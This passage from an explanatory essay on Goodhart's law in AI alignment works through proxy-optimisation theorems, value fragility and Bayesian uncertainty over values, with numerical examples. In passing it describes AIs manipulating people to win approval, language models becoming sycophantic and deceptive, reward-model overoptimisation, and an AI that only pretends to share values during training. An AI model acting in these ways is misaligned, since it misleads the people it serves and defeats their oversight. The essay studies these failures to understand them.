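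He does not deny that AIs go wrong. OpenAI trained an AI on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The boat went round in circles collecting the same bonuses, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race. On any sensible reading of the designers' wishes, this was a failure. The same is true of the heroin example. People also have preferences about how others interpret them, and few would accept a reading that treats a craving as their deepest value.

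The argument therefore doesn't need a unique V. An outcome is a clear error if T ranks it above the present state of the world but every reasonable reading of what a group of people want ranks it below. As before, a search for the highest T can end at such an outcome because it uses no information except T.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* supports this with a theorem about proxies that omit some of the things people care about. When resources are limited, maximising such a proxy eventually drives everything it omits to the lowest possible level, because any resources spent there could have raised the proxy. People end up worse off than before if some omitted thing is now above its minimum and every achievable world in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one. This condition requires only a ranking of outcomes from better to worse, which may be incomplete. For example,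 a university department that maximises its number of publications will end up with papers of the least possible significance, and we can tell that the department has got worse without a numerical scale of research success. The theorem describes the long run, though, and does not directly cover a T that includes everything people care about but gives some things the wrong weight.

If Steiner is right, the argument no longer applies to outcomes on which reasonable readings of human values disagree. For example, an AI might offer to copy people's minds into computers by a process that destroys their brains. Some readings would favour this and others would forbid it, and people might judge the offer mainly by how much they trusted the way the AI had arrived at it. There may then be no fact about whether T is too high.

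## Why predictions about value are especially fragile

A prediction is value-laden if its correctness depends on what people value as well as on facts. "This bridge will hold a 40-tonne lorry" is a factual prediction, while "people would endorse this future" is value-laden. Many everyday predictions mix the two, such as whether a bridge is safe enough, which depends on both the steel and how much risk people will accept for a cheaper crossing. An AI that offered to copy people's minds into computers might predict every physical detail of the process and everything the copies would say afterwards. It could still be wrong about whether people should accept, because that also depends on what they value.

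The optimiser's curse affects predictions about facts as well as predictions about value. An engineer who uses a flawed simulator to search millions of bridge designs will tend to pick one whose strength the simulator overestimates. But errors in predictions about value are harder to find and correct.

### Bridges and futures

Engineers who disagree about a bridge can load it until it bends. They all see the same gauge reading, and they can use it to correct the simulator and search again. After many such tests, they also know how large the simulator's errors usually are, which they need for the Bayesian correction.

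No measurement settles a dispute about value in this way. If two AIs disagree about whether people would endorse a future, they can consult only people's choices, opinions and brains, and this evidence needs interpreting, because behaviour alone does not establish what somebody wants. Even building the future might not settle the matter. Its inhabitants might approve of it because it is good, or because they have adapted to it and know nothing else. Like charity evaluators, who never observe a programme's true effect, the AIs have to guess how large their own errors are.

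An AI also has less reason to look for its errors about value. If it is wrong about steel, its bridges fall down and it misses its goals, whatever they are. But if its formal target T is wrong, it can achieve T perfectly, and by its own standard nothing has gone wrong. Yudkowsky similarly argued in 2009 that an AI that wants only paperclips has no other motive that would lead it to protect human values.

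People's judgements are also least reliable in the unfamiliar situations that a strong search reaches. Most people can compare two jobs or two holidays because they have seen how such things turn out, but few have a settled opinion on whether a million slightly different copies of one person are better than a thousand strangers. Familiar options are a tiny fraction of all possible options, so a wide search will probably find its highest scores among unfamiliar ones. A simulator of steel can also fail outside its tested range, but engineers can make a sample and test it there. To check a prediction about value in an unfamiliar situation, we can only ask the same people, who are unsure themselves.

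Some alignment researchers think the deeper difficulty is that people may not yet know what they would value in a strange situation, so there may be no answer for an AI to learn from them. People could reflect for longer before deciding, but someone would have to judge which kinds of reflection lead to better answers, and that judgement also depends on values.

Finally, an AI can change the judgement it is predicting. It can make a prediction that people will approve of a plan come true by persuading them, whereas predicting that a bridge will hold does not strengthen the bridge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 per cent of people would approve of a good plan presented honestly, and 99 per cent of a worse plan after a clever campaign. An AI that maximises predicted approval chooses the worse plan, and its prediction is accurate. More data on approval would only improve its campaigns.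 Neth sees a mild form of this in current language models, which become sycophantic and deceptive because users like it. Some factual predictions can also cause what they predict, as when a forecast that a bank will fail starts a run on it, but predictions of approval have this weakness almost by definition.

Engineers could instead define T by what people think now, before the AI has influenced them. This protects people's judgement from later manipulation, but they then have to judge a future they have never seen from a description the AI may have written. It also holds them to their current values, which they might have wanted to develop. If people live in the future for a while before judging it, they know it better, but the AI has had time to change them. Protecting people from manipulation therefore tends to leave them less informed.

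### When a small error costs little

These weaknesses make it likely that U contains errors nobody has found. How much harm the errors do is a separate matter, and in one case they do very little. Suppose that U never differs from V by more than a small amount ε, for any option at all. Let k be the option with the highest U and m the option with the highest V. Then:

V(k) ≥ U(k) − ε ≥ U(m) − ε ≥ V(m) − 2ε

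The first and last steps hold because U and V are always within ε of each other, and the middle step holds because k has the highest U. The AI's choice is therefore worth at most 2ε less than the best option, however many options it searches. If V runs from 0 to 100 and U is never wrong by more than 1 point, even a perfect maximiser of U chooses an option worth at most 2 points less than the best one.

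Goodhart's curse can be severe only if U is badly wrong somewhere, as the smile maximiser's was outside the cases its engineers had checked.

Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that human value is "fragile", meaning that the future could lose almost all its worth if an AI got just one part of human values wrong. In his examples, an AI that shared every human value except the dislike of boredom might fill the universe with a single excellent experience, repeated for ever. One that lacked only a concern for contact with reality might put everyone into pleasant simulations. One that lacked only a concern for consciousness might build a thriving civilisation in which nobody feels anything.

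### Proxies that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) turned this idea into a mathematical model. People care about several attributes of the world, and V rises with each. A robot maximises a proxy U that rises with some of these attributes and does not depend on the others. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. The model makes almost no assumptions about how the robot searches.

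In this model, maximising such a proxy provably drives everything the proxy omits to its lowest possible level if the world settles into a final state.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and V is the sum of the four. Users' attention and page space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

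Suppose revenue and engagement quality both start at 3, diversity and well-being both start at 6, and none of them can fall below 0. V is then 18 and the proxy is 6. The system might first move all four attributes to 5, which raises V to its maximum of 20 and the proxy to 10. But it can still raise the proxy by lowering diversity and well-being further. It ends with revenue and engagement quality at about 7.1 and the other two at 0. The proxy is then at 14.1, and V has fallen to the same value.

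Their main theorem shows that such losses can be arbitrarily large if a compactness condition holds. For every value u, the set of states that are within the resource limit and worth at least u must be closed and bounded. This set is defined without the lower limits on the attributes. Roughly, if the robot changes the world far enough in any direction, the result either exceeds the resource limit or is worth less than u. Diminishing returns can satisfy this condition, for example when each further unit of an attribute adds less value for the resources it uses.

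If compactness holds, maximising the proxy will push V below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy omits, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. By the same theorem, compactness is also necessary for this guarantee.

### Neth's two-feature world

Neth uses a smaller example to examine the condition. People care about happiness, x, and beauty, y, and V = x + y. Neither can fall below 0, and resources limit them to states where

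2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

The best state has x and y both at about 3.32, so V is about 6.64. Suppose beauty is hard to measure and an AI maximises x alone. It reduces y to 0, which leaves 2^x = 19, so x and V are both about 4.25.

Whether this is a failure depends on where the world started. V falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world started at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it started at (2, 2), which leaves people slightly better off than if the AI had done nothing.

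Neth's example satisfies compactness, yet maximising the wrong thing helped people when the world started at (2, 2), because beauty could fall only so far. The table shows what happens if beauty can fall further.

| Lowest possible beauty | Final happiness | Final V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −2 | 4.30 | 2.30 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |

The AI gives up 10 units of beauty for 0.07 units of happiness because its score doesn't include beauty. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem guarantees this kind of loss only if the lowest values are low enough, and in the real world they may not be. Neth argues that, in this respect, compactness is too weak to explain why proxies fail.

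He also considers it too strong, because it excludes every V that has a lower limit. For example, replacing x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)) keeps the ranking of states the same but confines V to values between 0 and 1. The best state is still (3.32, 3.32), and an AI that maximises x still ends up in the corner. But compactness no longer holds, because every feasible state now has a value of at least 0, and the set of feasible states is unbounded without the lower limits on x and y. Since rescaling V doesn't change the failure, a condition that explains the failure should still hold.

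Neth proposes two replacements:

- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state where V is highest, at least one feature that the proxy omits is above its minimum.
- Actual Balance: some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one.

If Minimal Balance holds, maximising the proxy cannot lead to the best state. If Actual Balance holds, people eventually end up worse off than before, like the university department that maximised its publications. Neth's example satisfies Minimal Balance wherever the world starts, since the best state contains plenty of beauty. It satisfies Actual Balance if the world starts at (3, 3), but not if it starts at (2, 2), because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25.

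He defends Minimal Balance by comparing the features to people bargaining over a fixed budget. A proxy represents only some of the features, just as a negotiator might represent only some of the people, and a fair settlement would rarely leave the rest with nothing. Minimal Balance is plausible but does not always hold. Suppose true value is V = x + 2y, the budget is x + y ≤ 5, and the proxy is y alone. The AI spends everything on y, which is also what people would want, because each unit of y is worth more than the unit of x it replaces.

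The two conditions also distinguish loss relative to the best state from loss relative to the starting point. In Neth's example, maximising x gives about 2.4 less value than the best state, so people should discover V and maximise it instead if doing so would use up less than 2.4 in value. Maximising x lowers value by 1.75 from a starting point of (3, 3) but raises it by 0.25 from (2, 2).

Actual Balance is the more relevant condition for AI risk, and it is more likely to hold the better things already are. This is because people with decent lives have much to lose from an AI that ignores something they care about, while people in misery might gain even from an AI that maximises a crude proxy for their values.

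### Errors that a test can miss

A learned U probably won't ignore beauty altogether. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* examines what can go wrong when researchers release an AI only if tests show that its values match people's closely enough. It models an optimiser as anything that, given a U and an amount of power, makes some states of the world more likely than others. With no power, the optimiser leaves the probabilities unchanged. More power never lowers the average U, and as power grows without limit, the probability that U is within any given distance of its maximum, however small, approaches 1.

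The paper calls U catastrophic for V if unlimited power takes the average V down to its lowest possible value, whatever the starting probabilities and the optimiser. A weaker version requires only that the average V end no higher than some level η. Both definitions are demanding, because a U that leads to disaster under only some optimisers doesn't qualify.

In the paper's railway example, two trains approach a junction, and an AI can set each of two switches to straight or turn. People most want both trains to go straight, which they score at 0.9. They give scores of 0.7 and 0.4 to the two settings in which only one train turns. If both turn, they crash, which people score at 0. The AI has the same scores except that it gives the crash a 1.

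The paper's standard optimiser multiplies the starting probability of each state by e^(k × U), where k is the optimisation power, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If all four settings start out equally likely, this gives:

| Optimisation power k | Chance of a crash | Average V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 0.00 |

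With the correct scores, the average V would be 0.87 at a power of 10.

The AI agrees with people about three settings out of four, so it would pass any test that allows a quarter of its scores to be wrong. The general theorem for finite worlds assumes that scores run from 0 to 1 and that people give no state a perfect 1. A catastrophic U can then pass any test that allows even one wrong score, because giving the worst state a 1 is enough to rank it above all the others. This is true even of a junction with 20 switches, which has more than a million settings.

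The requirement is less strict if people consider some states perfect. If the AI also scores one of those at 1, it might settle there, so a U is certain to be catastrophic only if it is wrong about every perfect state as well as the worst one. With a thousand perfect states, that takes at least 1,001 errors, so people are safer when they consider more states perfect.

Because most of the real world changes smoothly, the paper also considers whether a continuous U could go so wrong at a single point. Here, a world is described by n numbers between 0 and 1, such as the positions of atoms in a box. U and V must be continuous, and each must reach both 0 and 1. The researchers sample states at random and accept the AI if the probability that U and V differ by more than a tolerance α is below β.

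For every V, and however small α and β are, there is a catastrophic U that passes. The proof constructs one by starting with V and moving its highest and lowest scores slightly towards the middle, by less than α, so that no state scores 1. It then adds a thin spike that rises to 1 at a state where V is 0, and a second spike that drops to 0 at some other state, to keep the full range of scores. The tip of the first spike is now the only state with a score of 1, so a strong enough optimiser ends up in the worst possible state. If the spikes are thin enough, random sampling will hardly ever find them.

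If the world has many dimensions, the spikes don't have to be very thin for tests to miss them. In ten dimensions, a spike with a radius a tenth of the cube's width takes up about one part in four billion of the space, so a million random checks would almost certainly miss it. Checking the worst state would not help much either, because the spike could be right beside it. An AI that chose among a million random options would almost certainly miss the spike too, so the danger comes from an AI whose search goes far beyond the test.

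This does not contradict the 2ε limit. In these constructions U is wrong in very few places, but its error there is as large as possible, and a test that counts how often U is wrong cannot rule this out.

### Wrong weights

The paper's third model uses a proxy that includes every attribute people care about, as Neth suggested. U and V both rise with every attribute, but their trade-offs between attributes may differ. The worst outcomes of maximising U then lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. If the possible states are bounded, there is a U that leads to a V of η or less exactly when some state on the frontier has a V of η or less.

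The paper's example is an AI that runs a restaurant and cares about how many meals it serves and how satisfied its customers are. It can buy good ingredients and serve a few fine meals, or buy cheap ingredients and serve many bad ones. For some U that rises with both quantity and satisfaction, the best plan is to serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction completely.

The theorem is partly reassuring, because maximising any such U at least takes the world to the frontier. In Neth's two-feature world, every state on the frontier has a V of at least 4.25. If the world starts at (2, 2), where V is 4, maximising any U that rises with both happiness and beauty therefore improves the world. A complete catastrophe, in which V falls to its lowest possible value, requires a state on the frontier that is also the worst possible state by some reasonable weighting. The paper describes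 worlds with such states as possible but not very natural.

How much value is lost to a wrong weighting depends on the shape of the frontier. Suppose that V = 2x + y but the AI maximises x + 2y, swapping the weights of the two features. Under the limit x + y ≤ 5, the AI chooses (0, 5), which is worth 5 to people, half of the 10 they could have had. Under Neth's limit, 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, the AI's choice is worth 9.2 and the best state 10.2, a loss of about a tenth. The loss is smaller under Neth's limit because each further unit of one feature requires giving up more of the other, so the AI chooses some of each even with the wrong weights.

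In Neth's world, the weights would have to be very wrong to do as much damage as leaving out beauty did. When V = x + y, an AI gives up beauty completely only if it weights happiness at least 19 times as heavily as beauty. If it weights happiness twice as heavily, V falls only from 6.64 to 6.47. Yudkowsky's examples, which remove a value altogether, are therefore a poor guide to what happens when an AI gives that value slightly too little weight.

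### Would training produce such a U?

All these theorems prove that a bad U exists and can pass a test, but the paper acknowledges that they don't show training would produce one. The spiked U is an artificial construction, and according to the paper, the most natural functions that pass a strict test would probably fit people's values well. Calculating the chance of a catastrophe would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible U. Training seems more likely to produce simple functions, but which functions count as simple depends on the language used to describe them, so the paper leaves the question open.

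Some evidence suggests that real networks have errors somewhat like the spikes. The adversarial examples that fool image classifiers are very rare among random images, but a deliberate search finds them easily. Reward models also overrate some answers that only a wide search turns up, such as the tornado in Gao and colleagues' riddle. In those experiments, however, the average gold score declined gradually instead of dropping straight to the worst possible value.

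Katja Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts, doubts that such errors would be disastrous. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she objects that Yudkowsky's examples show only what happens when some component of value is left out entirely. Human faces are "fragile" in this sense too, because a face without a nose doesn't look normal, but networks that learn from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. A child drawing a face from memory might leave it out, just as a person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom. An AI that learns from a lot of data should make much smaller errors, and Grace can't think of a concrete small error that would be catastrophic. She asks whether an AI with a slightly different concept of justice, or one that values satisfaction a little more relative to joy, would really ruin the future.

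The usual reply is that a face generator produces typical faces, similar to the ones it learned from, whereas a maximiser would look for the image with the highest possible score for being a face. When researchers freely adjust an image to make part of a vision network respond as strongly as possible, they tend to get noise and fine, repetitive, unrecognisable patterns. By analogy, an AI that had learned human values as well as networks have learned faces could describe a good future when asked for a typical example, but still choose a terrible one when it searched for the highest score.

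Grace's defenders can answer that nobody has to maximise a learned U. A face generator set to its most typical output produces an ordinary face, and people don't usually arrange their lives to maximise the response of a circuit in their brains. This is a good answer for an AI that imitates or satisfies people, but it leaves the problem unsolved for an AI that maximises U. Grace doubts that economic pressure will favour pure maximisers, partly because users who can't specify exactly what they want would find them hard to use safely.

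Another reply is that "small" has no fixed meaning here. Two descriptions of human values may seem almost identical to a person but be far apart in a network's terms, or the reverse. Grace treats the distance between the AI's values and people's as a single quantity that shrinks with more data. But the 2ε limit depends on the largest error among all the options the AI can reach, and more examples of ordinary life may hardly affect that error. She also makes an exception for an AI that only pretends to share people's values during training, since its real values might be nothing like theirs.

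Part of the disagreement is over the standard of proof. Grace asks what will probably happen. Some of her critics think an AI should be at least as well understood as a record-breaking bridge before anyone relies on it, and that past success with smaller bridges is not enough. Both sides could be right, since a U might well be good enough even if no one can confirm it beforehand.

### Differences between people

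Grace's other main argument is that human values span a range. People's values differ, probably even after long reflection, and the same person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. If an AI's values fall within this range, a future under its control should be no worse, on average, than one under some other human's control. Nobody knows how close to human values an AI's values need to be.

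The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that the strongest form of the fragility claim applies between two people as much as between people and an AI. If any slight difference in values ruins the future under extreme optimisation, each of us should expect to find almost anyone else's ideal future nearly worthless. Carlsmith would not be surprised if many of those futures turned out to be very good by his own standards. If they are, small differences in values do not always ruin the future, even under strong optimisation.

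The comparison has limits. People have similar bodies and brains and a long history of living together, so one person's values may resemble another's in ways that a network's learned values don't. No one has had the power to carry out the kind of search Yudkowsky imagines, so we haven't seen what any person's values would lead to under it. History offers some evidence about people with great power, but none about people who could rearrange all matter.

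Carlsmith also thinks the standard example of the paperclip maximiser makes fragility look more general than it is, because the maximiser's goal is very different from human values. A fairer test is an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd concepts of all three. It is much less clear how hard that AI would have to optimise before its actions became terrible. Some values also aren't fragile in the usual way. A person whose main concern is that nobody suffers, for example, would have little objection to a universe full of paperclips.

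He suggests that value would be less fragile if the AI also cared at least a little about how things go by other people's standards. Suppose it spent 1 per cent of the resources in reach on what people want. That could secure most of what people care about if good lives for everyone need only a tiny share of those resources, but people would still lose nearly everything if their values call for as much as possible of something. Either way, the AI would have to predict what people want in order to spend that 1 per cent well, and it could still overrate some ways of spending it.

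## Whether uncertainty about values removes the curse

An AI that is unsure what people value can assign a probability to each of many utility functions they might have, then choose the option with the highest expected score, which is the average across those functions weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an AI is designing a town and thinks it 70 per cent likely that residents care mainly about quiet and 30 per cent likely that they care mainly about company. A plan that scores 80 by the first function and 20 by the second has an expected score of 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20, or 62.

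Some writers argue that uncertainty about human values protects an AI from Goodhart's curse. They are right if the AI's probabilities are correct, so most of the dispute is about what happens when those probabilities are wrong.

### Why a correct distribution is enough

A team at the AI Safety Camp, a research programme, set out the argument in *AISC team report* (2023). Suppose the AI observes a score for every option, and let u stand for the whole set of scores. Let f(u, a) be the average true value of option a across all the situations in which the AI would observe those scores. The AI picks the option a* with the highest f. Then:

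average of f(u, a*) = average over u of [average V(a*) given u] = average of V(a*)

The first step uses the definition of f, and the second averages over every set of scores the AI might observe. As with the Bayesian correction for the optimiser's curse, the AI's choice depends only on what it has observed, so its estimate for the chosen option stays unbiased however many options it compared.

The errors don't have to follow a bell curve. In one of the team's examples, some options have much larger errors than others, and the AI can't see which. A very high score then suggests a large error, so the expected true value falls back towards the average as the score rises. An AI with the correct distribution therefore picks an option with a moderate score. In another example, scores tend to be off by about −1, 0 or 1. If true values lie between −0.5 and 0.5, an option that scores 0.4 is probably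 good, but one that scores 0.6 is probably bad, with a score about 1 too high.

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski (2019) rejects the proposal to maximise the expected score, but he grants that it would work under two conditions. If the true utility function really came from the AI's distribution, and the AI also knew everything that could count as evidence, maximising the expected score would avoid every kind of Goodhart error, because the AI would already have modelled the extreme cases and the adversaries correctly.

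### Telling the AI that its goal is incomplete

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot reveal what people want, still thinks uncertainty can defeat Goodhart's law. Engineers usually know a lot about how their description of human values falls short, and he wants them to include that knowledge in the AI's goal.

Armstrong illustrates this with a robot that has to cross a room quickly. Its designers penalise it for running over a baby, so it avoids the baby but crushes vases they forgot to mention. He suggests that they present the baby as one example of the things people value. From other examples, the robot might estimate that people care about one object in six, which would give it a reason to avoid objects that nobody had mentioned.

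People may be overconfident about how complete their list is, but the robot can learn about this overconfidence too. Suppose the designers first say that they value one object in twelve, then one in nine after some breakages, then one in six. The robot can notice that they keep revising the figure upwards, and go straight to an estimate of one in three.

*Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (Armstrong, 2018) gives a numerical model with 1,005 variables, all starting at 0. The AI knows five variables that people care about. It also knows that they care about 100 of the other 1,000, but not which 100. It has a budget of 1,000, and spending x on a variable raises it to √x. The table compares three goals when the same spending raises every variable equally.

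| What the AI maximises | Each known variable | Each uncertain variable | Average of the 105 that matter | Lowest of the 105 that matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five known variables | 14.1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Expected average of the 105 that matter | 8.2 | 0.8 | 1.17 | 0.8 |
| Expected minimum of the 105 that matter | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The first AI neglects everything its designers failed to name. The second puts some resources into every variable, because the first units of each take little to produce and each uncertain variable has a 10 per cent chance of mattering. The third has the right goal if human value is so fragile that a future is only as good as its worst feature. All three maximise expected utility and differ only in how much of the designers' knowledge their goals include.

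Armstrong then made some of the uncertain variables much harder to raise. An AI that maximises the expected average leaves these near zero. An AI that maximises the expected minimum neglects them only when there are few. Once there are 40, the chance that people care about at least one is nearly 99 per cent, so this second AI raises all 1,005 variables together.

This model assumes that the designers have already listed the 1,000 variables and know that more of each is better. Armstrong (2021), in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, accepts that the problem returns if a key variable is missing from the list. It also returns if the designers list something essential, such as the existence of conscious minds, as merely desirable, because the AI may then trade it away. Misjudging how many of the listed variables matter does less harm, because it only changes the weights by a constant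 factor, and the AI still gives every variable some protection.

### When an uncertain AI hedges

An AI that is uncertain about human values doesn't necessarily divide its efforts among the things people might want. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) describes a robot that thinks there is a 50.1 per cent chance that people want it in the left-hand square and a 49.9 per cent chance that they want it in the right-hand one. It earns one point for each turn in the correct square. To maximise its expected score, it goes left and stays there for ever, just as it would if it were certain that people wanted it there.

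Armstrong does not consider this a mistake. Someone who wanted the robot on the right would have agreed to the rule before learning the probabilities, because alternating between the squares wastes turns. He thinks the example feels wrong because people's real preferences have diminishing returns. If the reward for each further turn in a square shrinks even slightly, the best policy returns to both squares again and again. The robot also compromises if it can reach a square worth 0.7 by the first function and 0.5 by the second, where the expected score is 0.60 per turn, compared with 0.501 for going left.

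Armstrong concludes that people need not unduly fear Goodhart effects if four conditions hold. The AI must average over the possible functions instead of adopting the most likely one. The ideal function must be among them, and the AI must not give it a lower probability merely because it is complicated. The AI must put all the functions on a comparable scale, or it will maximise whichever has the largest numbers. If the ideal function has diminishing returns, the AI's model must include them. He expects the second condition to be the hardest to meet.

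### Mixtures, calibration and realizability

In 2019, Demski withdrew his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats the regressional kind of Goodhart error. He starts from the intuition that an average of many almost-right functions is itself only almost right, so if optimising one of them is dangerous, optimising the average is too. The average may withstand more optimisation before it fails, but he sees no reason why it should withstand an unlimited amount.

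Part of this intuition is mathematically correct. For a fixed distribution, expected utility is a single function of the AI's options, so the AI maximises it exactly as it would any other U. But the intuition doesn't refute the Safety Camp team's derivation, because the average over a *correct* distribution is the best possible estimate of V. Demski therefore has to show that the AI's distribution will be wrong in ways that matter.

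His next argument is about calibration. An AI's estimates are calibrated if no systematic correction, up or down, would improve them. Suppose that options with an estimate above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. A calibrated learner would notice this and lower those estimates, and its top choices would then have estimates just below 0.99. A Bayesian learner is certain to do the same only if the truth is among its hypotheses, an assumption called realizability, though many people assume that any Bayesian learner does.

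Otherwise, a learner can become almost certain of something false. Suppose it believes that a coin lands heads either 90 per cent or 10 per cent of the time, but the coin is actually fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by nine, and each tail divides them by nine. After 100 tosses, one side typically leads by about eight, which makes the odds about 43 million to one. If heads leads, the learner is practically certain that nine tosses in ten will land heads. A later run of tails can make it just as certain that nine in ten will land tails. The learner never becomes calibrated, even though it applies Bayes' rule correctly throughout.

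Demski thinks realizability is unrealistic for an AI that is a small part of the world it models, because the world is far more complicated than any distribution the AI can compute. Realizability is especially doubtful for values, because there may be no true utility function for the AI's hypotheses to include. A learner can get calibration by other methods, but only for the kinds of cases it meets often, so calibration helps against regressional error but not extremal error.

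### How much weight the true function needs

Even if the true value function is among an AI's hypotheses, the AI may choose actions that score badly on it because they score well on the others. In Demski's rough analysis, the true function is guaranteed some consideration only if the AI gives it a probability above one half.

Suppose every candidate function scores plans from 0 to 100, and the AI gives the true one, V, a probability of w. The best plan by V then has an expected score of at least 100w. A plan that is worthless by V has an expected score of at most 100(1 − w), which it reaches if every other function gives it 100. If w is 0.6, the AI will never choose a worthless plan, because that plan's expected score is at most 40 and the best plan by V has at least 60. If w is 0.4, the AI may choose a worthless plan, because that plan's expected score can be as high as 60 and the best plan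 by V is only guaranteed 40.

The threshold is lower if the AI can find a good compromise. The table gives the lowest true value the AI's choice could have, first when no compromise exists and then when some plan scores 90 on every function.

| Probability of the true function | Lowest possible V, no compromise | Lowest possible V, with a compromise worth 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 89 | 89 |
| 0.6 | 33 | 83 |
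| 0.4 | 0 | 75 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Demski acknowledges that good compromises are likely, since the functions that remain plausible all fit the same evidence about people. But that evidence comes from familiar situations, so the functions will agree mostly about familiar plans, and a wide search also includes unfamiliar ones. Suppose ten functions each have a probability of 0.1. A familiar plan scores 60 on all ten, while a strange plan scores 100 on nine and 0 on the tenth. The AI chooses the strange plan because its expected score is 90, even though people get nothing if the tenth function is the true one.

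A commenter on Demski's post replied that an AI would ask people about any plan on which its hypotheses disagreed. That is a good reason to expect sensible behaviour early on. Demski answered that an AI would give up only so much to get information, and that the available evidence may not be able to distinguish some hypotheses. The AI would then optimise a mixture of the remaining hypotheses.

If the AI's numbers are right, the strange plan is the correct gamble, since people get 100 nine times out of ten. Anyone who objects must think either that the probabilities are wrong or that a score of 0 understates how bad the other outcome would be.

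### Armstrong's answer

In the comments under Demski's post, Armstrong agreed that realizability is necessary but said he could get it by definition. In his research, a specified process constructs a person's utility function from evidence and a set of normative assumptions, so the correct function is whatever that process produces. The AI must then start with a huge set of possible functions to be sure of including the right one. This makes T realizable, but T can still differ from V.

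He also denied that the AI has to foresee every future problem. It only needs a goal that will lead it to recognise each problem as a problem when it arises.

Finally, he argued that the threshold of one half applies only if true value is roughly proportional to resources. If losing any one essential thing would be very bad for people, the AI will avoid plans that might take it away. In the example with ten functions, suppose the tenth gives the strange plan a score of −1,000 because the plan destroys something essential. The plan's expected score falls from 90 to −10, and the AI chooses the familiar plan.

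This answer works best if value is fragile under all the candidate functions. Armstrong's conditions require the AI to put the functions on a comparable scale. If only the tenth function can go down to −1,000, rescaling it to run from 0 to 100 compresses its other scores. The strange plan then scores 90 again, against about 64 for the familiar one. If all ten functions run from −1,000 to 100 and the AI rescales them all, the familiar plan scores about 96 and the strange one still scores 90. The AI is then cautious because every function scores a catastrophe far below a missed opportunity.

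Demski mentions an alternative to averaging, in which the AI raises each function's score to the power of its probability and multiplies the results. A single score of 0 makes the product 0, so the strange plan loses to the familiar one. But if the tenth function gives the strange plan 1 instead of 0, the product is about 63, and the strange plan wins again. He offered the idea to show that averaging is not the only choice, and expected it to have its own problems.

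### The same problem one level up

The Safety Camp team concluded that Bayesian reasoning can overcome Goodhart's law in principle, but that the problem can return if the distribution is wrong. Their derivation uses an ideal distribution that includes everything the AI could know. A real AI has only an estimate of it, partly because exact Bayesian calculation takes too much computation and partly because nobody knows how to specify the prior. The AI therefore maximises expected value under the estimated distribution as a proxy for expected value under the ideal one. The team calls this a second-level Goodhart's law.

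An AI could add a second distribution to represent its uncertainty about the first, but it would have to estimate the second one too. The team hopes that the first level of Bayesian reasoning reduces the damage, and suspects that further levels add little. If a second level improved the AI's estimates, the AI must have built the first level badly. The team also says it is confused about what makes a distribution ideal, and whether each situation has only one ideal distribution.

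How much the first level helps depends on the AI's largest errors. If its expected scores are always within ε of the ideal ones, its choice is at most 2ε worse in expected value than the best option, by the same argument as for any other U. If the functions in a mixture err in different directions, the mixture is likely to have smaller errors than a single guess, but averaging doesn't correct an omission they all share.

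### Caution as a separate proposal

An AI that maximises an expected score takes no account of risk, so it is indifferent between a certain score of 50 and an even chance of 0 or 100. Some researchers therefore want the AI to prefer options whose scores it is sure about, or to judge each option by the lowest score that any plausible function gives it.

Roger Dearnaley, another writer on alignment, defends a version of this in *Approximate Bayesian Reasoning*. A real AI may not have the true hypothesis among those it considers, may start with a bad prior and may calculate its updates only roughly, so the optimiser's curse applies to its expected scores. He proposes that the AI estimate the standard deviation of the error in each expected score and subtract a multiple of it before choosing. The multiple should grow with the number of serious contenders. He subtracts two standard deviations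 for 40 contenders and five for 200,000, although about 4.4 would be enough for 200,000 if the errors followed a bell curve.

In Yudkowsky's example of ten options, where the bad ones have much larger errors, subtracting two standard deviations from each estimate cuts the chance of picking a bad one from about 90 per cent to about 5 per cent. To make this correction, the AI has to know how large its errors are, but it doesn't have to know what such options are usually worth, as it would for shrinkage.

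Dearnaley concedes that real errors may have heavier tails than a bell curve and that many options share the same errors. Because the required multiple grows so slowly with the number of contenders, he thinks a rough count of them is good enough. For plans far outside the AI's experience, he would also have it look for new hypotheses that fit all the evidence so far but imply that the plan would go badly.

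Armstrong objects to the more extreme rule of judging every option by its worst plausible score, because it ignores how much is at stake on each side. If something essential may already be missing, an AI following this rule would give up almost any amount of everything else for a minute chance of restoring it. He argues more generally that anyone with a good reason to expect the rule to work can include that reason in the AI's distribution, where the AI can weigh it against other considerations.

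A commenter replied with the example of a driver who has to cross a minefield. The driver knows how many mines there are, but not where an opponent has put them. The driver should plan for the worst arrangement, because the opponent will have chosen it. When an AI chooses among plans, its own search picks out the ones it has most overrated, so even without an opponent, treating its errors as spread at random would be too optimistic.

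### Pessimistic reward models

Developers can apply the same idea to language models by training several reward models and lowering the score of any output on which they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the common ways of combining the scores are versions of one formula:

pessimistic score = −β × ln(average of e^(−r/β))

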